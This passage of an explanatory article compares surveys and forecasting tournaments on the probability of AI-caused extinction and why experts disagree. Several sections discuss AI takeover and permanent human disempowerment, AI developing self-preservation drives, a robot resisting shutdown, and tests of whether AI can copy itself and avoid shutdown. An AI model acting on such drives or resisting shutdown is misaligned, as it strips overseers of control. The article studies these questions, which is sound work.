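Sorting the replies also took judgement, as Karanam acknowledges. A colleague might have put some of them elsewhere, and the team does not report how often two people sorting independently would have agreed. She adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Four categories besides existential risk cover similar ground:

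| Category | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified fears) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Total, if no reply appears twice | 12.0% |

So at most 12% of respondents named a worry of this kind. The true figure could be as low as 4% if replies that mentioned one of these worries usually mentioned others too. Few replies fell into more than one of the four categories about how people use AI, since the shares of those categories add up to 26.8% and together they covered nearly 25% of replies. With similar overlap, the five categories in the table would cover about 11%. But replies seem more likely to mention both "rogue AI" and "human extinction" than both misuse and overuse, so the real figure may be lower.

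Even 11% is probably too high an estimate of the share of people worried about an existential catastrophe. The team's example of a reply about alignment concerns high-stakes decisions made with AI that may not share our interests, which could describe a bad loan system as well as a threat to human survival. Their example for advanced AI, "I think the most interesting one is AGI", expresses little alarm. The description of the existential risk category also includes catastrophic harm from which humanity might recover.

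The count may also miss some people. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that kills billions would probably have been counted under malicious use, which also includes worries about phone scams. Karanam notes that few of those who wrote about misuse specified what kind. The survey therefore puts a rough limit on how many researchers worry most about losing control of AI, but not on how many worry most about extreme disasters in general.

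### The quarrel over method

The UCL and AI Impacts teams have criticised each other's surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if their expertise let them see the future, and asks them for a probability of extinction without letting them frame the risks in other ways. They say this reveals very little about how varied or uncertain researchers' views are. That is partly unfair, since AI Impacts publishes the full spread of answers and also asks about other dangers. But researchers who think a probability of extinction is meaningless have no good way to express that view by entering a number.

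Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to the earlier version of the UCL report with four complaints. The UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for her own. The team did not appear to have tried to reduce or measure non-response bias. They had chosen whom to survey in a way that outsiders could not check, and they had apparently thrown out a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

The response rate depends on what one counts:

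| Stage of the UCL survey | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for the UCL survey, counting everyone who started it. Grace's figure of 4% for the same survey counts only the people in the final analysis. Her 15% for the AI Impacts survey counts everyone who answered at least one question, and 14% reached the end. On the closest comparison, people were about two and a half times as likely to finish the AI Impacts survey as the UCL one, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than 15% against 4% suggests. AI Impacts paid people and UCL didn't, which probably explains some of the difference.

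The 2026 paper largely answers two of the other complaints. It describes where the names came from and how many the team drew at random. It also explains that the analysis included only people who clicked "yes" on the consent form. It is hard to see why people who skipped a consent box would hold unusual views about extinction.

Grace's point about non-response bias still applies. The UCL team did not compare the people who replied with those who didn't, and they concede that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. It is unclear which way this would skew the result. Researchers who enjoy discussing the social effects of AI may have been keener to reply, and they might name bias or inequality more often than their colleagues would, but people who dread superintelligence might have been keener too.

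If 10% of the people who did not answer the open question would have named existential risk, three times the share among those who answered, the figure for everyone invited would be just under 10%. Existential risk would then be one of the most common worries, but nine in ten researchers would still have named something else. So the broad finding that most researchers worry more about other things would hold even with considerable nonresponse bias, though existential risk's exact place in the table might change.

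Neither team's respondents are typical of the people who build the most capable systems. Karanam ends her essay by urging readers to consider the concerns of "the people building it", but 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. She reports that about the same share of respondents in academia and industry cited existential risk. But industry here includes any firm, and a researcher improving a supermarket's inventory forecasts is not much closer to building superintelligence than a professor is.

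All the replies also date from the summer of 2024. Tech Brew noted that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The full analysis, which O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026, describes what worried researchers almost two years earlier.

### What other surveys add

The 54% of UCL respondents who thought AI's benefits exceeded its risks may include people who also thought the risks were large, another survey suggests. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) questioned 2,352 scientists who had published on AI, with a response rate of 8%. They used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of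 the public.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran a survey that covered the kind of ethics conferences Margaret Mitchell had found missing from the AI Impacts survey. It invited authors and speakers from 21 conferences on subjects including business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, and 1,013 people living in the United States replied between August and October 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, even with people who study ethics and policy in the sample, 47% of respondents were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the American public, the figures were 11% and 51%.

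Pew Research Center found that 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry. Most respondents in that survey were men, so its overall figures mainly reflect men's opinions. Pew also found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

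Pew did not weight its results, because nobody knows exactly who makes up the profession, and it says they represent only the people who replied. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, calls for even more caution. AAAI (2025) questioned its community for a report on the future of AI research, and 475 people answered, two thirds of them in academia and about a fifth of them students. Respondents could choose which themes to answer questions on. The published percentages on ethics and safety are consistent with a group of about 160 people, a third of the total, who presumably chose the theme because it interested them.

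Even in this group, respondents most often cited misinformation (75%) and privacy (59%) as the most pressing ethical challenges. But 56% also thought that people working on present problems and those working on long-term ones should coordinate better. A similar share of the 475 respondents, 36%, answered the questions on hype. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who chaired the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, reports that 79% of them disagreed that the current perception of AI's abilities matches reality. Some UCL respondents had the same complaint.

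The AAAI survey also suggests one reason why extinction might not feel urgent to researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who believes that AGI still requires a new discovery can reasonably put off worrying about what comes after it. AAAI published these answers in March 2025, and researchers who have since watched AI improve may have changed their minds. Respondents did care about who would control AGI, and 82% said that it should be under public control if private companies developed it.

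### How 5% and 3% can both be true

If asked what worries them most about their car, most drivers would probably mention repair bills, the price of fuel or a strange noise from the engine. Few would say they are afraid of dying in it. That is consistent with the fact that almost all of them wear a seat belt and many would admit, if asked, that a fatal crash is possible.

The two surveys of AI researchers differ in the same way. AI Impacts' 5% is a probability, while UCL's 3.4% is the share of people who put existential risk at the top of their list. In a group of a hundred researchers, three might think extinction more likely than not and worry about it most. Another fifty might put it at 5% or 10% but worry more about fraud, job losses or biased software, which they can already see. The other 47 might put it at 1% or less and also worry more about other things. The group's median estimate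 would be at least 5%, but only 3% would name extinction as their main worry.

Researchers in AI Impacts' own survey answered similarly about the problem Stuart Russell describes. Many more of them called it very important than thought it should come before other work. Grace says that, anecdotally, AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues than about human extinction. She ran the survey that produced the 5% figure, so she has no obvious motive to play down the danger.

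It is harder to know how firmly people believe the 5%. If they mean it, the low ranking reflects their priorities. If they made it up when asked, the low ranking is a reason to doubt the figure. Neither team asked the same researchers both questions, with the open one first. Doing so would help show which is true, especially if the survey then asked them to explain any large gap between their answers.

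The 5% figure, quoted alone, makes the field sound preoccupied with extinction, while the 3% figure makes it sound as if hardly anyone believes in the danger. Teresa would have been exactly at the 5% median in one survey and among the 97% in the other.

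## Do safety specialists and trained forecasters give different answers?

Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, give the lowest estimates of existential risk. Safety specialists give by far the highest, and the AI researchers' median of 5% falls in between. AI researchers know how the systems work, but few have practice in estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Superforecasters have that practice but mostly lack the technical knowledge. Safety specialists have thought about the danger longest, and many chose the work because they were already worried.

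### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, led the research team. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and disease, including about 30 on AI. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts as they debated in teams. The organisers said in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a recruiting notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the teams would also write explanations meant to change other people's minds.

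The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for questions that ran past 2030 they used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and whoever predicted the others best scored highest. The hope is that someone who can predict what careful people will conclude also understands the evidence well. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

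The Institute described the AI results in an article written with Rose Hadshar. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For a catastrophe caused by AI, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years (over 800 million people today), the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

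Individual answers varied widely around the medians. Seven participants put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the remaining experts and superforecasters, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

The AI experts in the tournament were not typical AI researchers. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants also spent months debating existential risk, which probably appealed most to people who already took it seriously.

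Giving answers as percentages may also have raised the numbers, as the "1 in X" experiment with college graduates suggests. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, replying to readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought this had affected the tournament's participants less than the graduates, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the organisers did not test it.

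### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other, although the organisers had hoped they would persuade each other. This is odd if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, because learning that a well-informed person disagrees with you is some reason to reconsider.

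Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially when nobody could soon prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be.

The pattern also fits a more charitable explanation. Someone who thinks the danger will begin when AI surpasses people, and expects that to take decades, should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. It is harder to find a charitable explanation for overestimating how many others agree.

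Some participants later gave more mundane reasons. They had debated in written comments with about a dozen people, most of whom they knew only by username. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the argument by then. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These recollections come from only a few people, but they suggest that the format was partly to blame. People who disagree about extinction might make more progress by talking for an afternoon than by exchanging written comments for four months.

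### The expert panel's forecasts in 2026

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. In June 2025 the Institute began surveying a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this group as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

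The panel answered questions about major risks between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Catastrophe again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

Respondents estimated the risk in two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI were:

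| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress therefore multiplies the risk by five for both 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030, although both 2030 probabilities are small. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

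In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, and roughly 30% in the slow one. So even experts who thought the absolute risk from AI was modest could consider it the largest single danger.

These figures do not give an overall probability of catastrophe, which would also depend on how likely each scenario is. In 2025 the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would judge the world of 2030 to be closest to the rapid scenario. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake. A predicted share of votes is different from a probability of winning, since someone can be certain that a candidate will get 23% of the vote and also certain that she will lose.

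Even in the rapid-progress scenario, the panel's median for 2100 was 10%, slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in the tournament without that assumption. Four years of fast progress are unlikely to have reassured people, so the difference probably comes from who took part. The panel's economists and policy specialists answered questions about AI progress much as its computer scientists did, so the tournament's stronger ties to effective altruism are a more likely explanation than the panel's mix of professions.

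The panel was much more confident that AI will do serious harm on a smaller scale. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, who have a reputation for playing down AI's dangers, gave a higher figure of 70%, and the public gave 35%.

### Safety leaders and a self-selected audience

In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed the people due to attend its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. The 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers put the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine were 70% or more.

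Most people who choose a career in preventing extinction think extinction is a serious possibility. Someone who studies the arguments and concludes that the risk is one in ten thousand will usually work on something else, and so will not be at the summit. The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned toward concern. One reader complained that the invitations had favoured a circle of people with similar views, who the reader thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. A survey author agreed that the invitations leaned that way, but doubted that the organisers' reading list had influenced the answers much.

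This doesn't show that the attendees are wrong. Their knowledge of the subject may be what worries them, just as a structural engineer may worry about a bridge that other people drive across without concern. But their median is not a reliable estimate of the views of AI researchers in general, or even of everyone working on AI safety.

The 25% also includes risks other than rogue AI, because the organisers' question did not name AI as the cause. One respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought that might not be bad. When the organisers asked where the field should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 respondents chose the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Respondents leaned slightly toward putting less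 effort into the danger of AI itself taking over.

The Harvard audience that came to hear Nate Soares speak in March 2026 was even more clearly self-selected. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer among 89 attendees was in the 40–60% range before the talk and the 60–80% range afterwards.

The table puts the groups side by side, with AI Impacts' survey of researchers for comparison.

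| Group | Date | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 12% |
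| Experts on the monthly panel | May–June 2026 | The same, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| Experts on the monthly panel | May–June 2026 | The same, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment (no date) | 5% |
| 59 safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 (no cause named) | 25% |
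| 89 people at a Harvard talk | March 2026 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded (no date) | 40–60% before, 60–80% after |

Only rows with the same question are directly comparable. An AI that killed a billion people and then broke down would count as a catastrophe in the tournament, but not as extinction. An AI that took permanent control but killed no one would count under the questions given to the researchers and safety leaders, but would meet neither of the tournament's definitions. These differences must explain some of the gap between the safety leaders' 25% and the tournament experts' 3%, but we can't tell how much from the wording alone.

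Other studies use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, applies it to a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. The tournament's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher, so comparing the two percentages would be meaningless.

### Who has predicted AI progress best?

The tournament included shorter-term questions, partly to find out whether accurate forecasters take a particular view of extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 were about AI capabilities, which both groups had underestimated.

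| What AI achieved | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

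The experts did better but were still surprised. They also tended to overestimate technological progress in other fields. Devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert in that field 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

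People who are very worried about AI have done fairly well at predicting its near-term progress. Epoch AI, an AI research group, analysed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. The group's median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual), but slightly overestimated AI's score on a programming test.

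That record counts against the idea that these people are worried because they are gullible about what AI can do. But they overestimated public concern about technology, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

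AI progress has continued to outpace forecasts. In April and May 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from a current level of 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

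In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day. The proof doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but few people who gave that forecast can have expected the event fourteen years before the deadline.

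If forecasters still underestimate progress, the rapid scenario is more likely than they think, and by their own estimates the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is closer to 10% than to 2%. Many have already revised their views. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's eventual importance about twice as much as the experts did, and they now expect AGI slightly sooner (a median of 2047 against 2050, if it arrives this century). The panel defines AGI as an affordable system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

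### Why a good record may not carry over to extinction

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions whose answers could be known within a couple of years. They could find similar past events, make a forecast, learn the answer and correct their habits. Nobody has had that kind of practice with human extinction. In the tournament data, people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction risk, so the results do not show that either side is more reliable.

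If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, that will be almost no evidence about which group judged the risk better. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.6% chance and the AI experts gave it 97%, a ratio of only 1.03. We can compare forecasts of football matches or elections over hundreds of cases, but here there is only one.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict other participants' forecasts, was meant to get around this. In both groups, the people who scored best gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, though that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar and the Institute admit that this may be because superforecasters are a small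 community who often discuss forecasts with one another.

AI systems may not solve this problem either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of question.

The superforecasters' 0.38% should probably be higher, though still below the experts' estimate. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or would transform the world as much. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist this century. If they shared the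 earlier group's view of its dangers, their overall estimate would be close to 1%. The superforecasters' slow timelines therefore explain part of the gap, but most of it remains when both groups assume that AGI will arrive.

The AI experts have a better record of predicting how fast AI will improve, which is a reason to give them more weight on that question. No group has a record of predicting what happens after AI surpasses people. Some well-informed people would support putting the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% or at 5%, but almost all of them would disagree with someone who is certain that it is zero or nearly 100%.

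The exact figure matters less for some decisions. The organisers asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share, including the superforecasters who thought extinction from it very unlikely. The organisers also asked participants to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. By the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to preventing nuclear war and put AI second.

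## Why do people who know the technology disagree?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts it below 1%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asks why people who understand how AI works can disagree this much. They may have read different arguments, made different assumptions about how machines and societies behave, or absorbed the views of the people they work with.

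### Have the sceptics read the arguments?

Severin Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Seven of the statements appear below, with the average rating in each group.

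| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
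| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The 77% in the first row (78% in the paper's abstract) is weaker evidence that researchers consider the danger serious than it may seem, because 43% also said that people overstate catastrophic risks. At least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A researcher who puts the risk at 2%, for example, can want colleagues to think about it and still find Hinton's 10–20% far too high.

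Field found two clusters of answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that its owners could switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted more caution. These are only tendencies, because Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, so many people could hold a mix of views.

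He also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea in Carlsmith's argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to seek resources and protect itself. 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

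Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was -0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Some of the correlation probably comes from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms because they work on the problem. Half the respondents also expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, so many must have met the idea, or thought of it themselves, without learning its name.

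The correlation also does not show that reading the safety literature makes people right. People who can explain what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, just as people who can explain herd immunity are probably more worried about measles. Only the worry about measles is well founded.

In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned each respondent a short passage: Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of rapid AI progress, or a *Wired* article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading would rarely overturn a view someone has held for years. Still, some sceptics had clearly understood what they read and rejected it,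 including one who objected that trends "cannot be used to predict the future".

### What happened when people argued for eight weeks

A better way to test the unfamiliarity explanation is to give sceptics plenty of time with the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023, after its tournament had failed to bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

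Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a collapse of civilisation by 2100. A collapse counted only if, for a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The definition excluded a future in which people lived comfortably under permanent machine rule. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with even that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI after GPT-4.

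By the end each side could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain their disagreement. The organisers had picked a small group of people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned participants. The results are therefore little help in estimating how common each view is, but they are good evidence about what separates the two sides.

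Sceptics and concerned participants disagreed surprisingly little about how powerful AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. The main difference was timing. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The two sides also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

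The two groups reached these judgements from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans on most continents drove many large animals to extinction. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics first wanted to see an AI system do something dangerous.

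Waiting to see what happens by 2030 would probably settle little of the disagreement. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by then and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

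This 5% is an average over both possible answers, and one answer could narrow the disagreement by more. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of an informative question for each side. A concerned person who puts the risk at 25% might drop to 6.2% if a reassuring event with a one-in-five chance happened, and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts it at 1% might rise to 3.4% after an alarming event, also with a one-in-five chance, and otherwise fall to 0.4%. If both events happened, these two people would nearly agree. But each event is unlikely, and the two sides would mostly be persuaded by different things: the concerned by progress in alignment research, and the sceptics by lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power.

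Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. That can be sensible, since a trusted colleague may have noticed something new, but it can also keep a whole group from changing its view because everyone is waiting for someone else to do so first.

The sceptics were not relaxed about the danger. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### LeCun's case that engineers can design safety in

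*Why They Disagree*, which examined debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, traces the dispute over existential risk to differing beliefs about whether engineers design the behaviour of complex systems or whether it emerges unplanned. It found no important difference in moral values. LeCun is the best-known advocate of the view that engineers design this behaviour.

LeCun thinks that intelligence doesn't bring with it a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and Anthony Zador argued that humans compete for power because they evolved as social animals that had to survive, and that a machine without this history has no reason to share the instinct. LeCun also thinks that language models are a poor route to human-level AI, because they lack a good model of the physical world and can't plan properly. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a different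 kind of system, which would predict the results of possible actions and choose the one with the lowest "cost". Engineers would fix part of that cost so that learning couldn't change it. For example, a kitchen robot could have a high fixed cost for moving a knife quickly near a person, and would reject any plan that included this. He expects engineers to refine such limits by trial and error, as they did with jet engines.

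Russell answers that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, since even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it when it is off. LeCun can reply that a competent engineer would add a large penalty for resisting. But the robot would then have to recognise every form of resistance, including talking its owner out of pressing the button. It would have to learn much of that from examples, so engineers could set the penalty and still be wrong about what the robot has learned to count as resistance.

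In practice, the leading companies are not building LeCun's system, and their training methods don't let anyone set a fixed cost function. If he is right, they have a good reason to switch to his design, but that doesn't show that the models they sell now are safe. He considers those models safe because he believes they will never become capable enough to be dangerous. Many researchers share his doubts about their potential, and only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with a language model, makes it harder to believe that such models are a dead end, though it isn't evidence that they have goals.

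### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI's capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but doubt that this will lead to existential catastrophe. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their case. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they clarify that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

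"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use them. Invention can be fast, but the other two steps are slow, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, the company Epic made a hospital tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment. After an experience like that, hospitals are careful about the next tool. Factories needed about 40 years to get much out of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in at most 3.5% of working hours.

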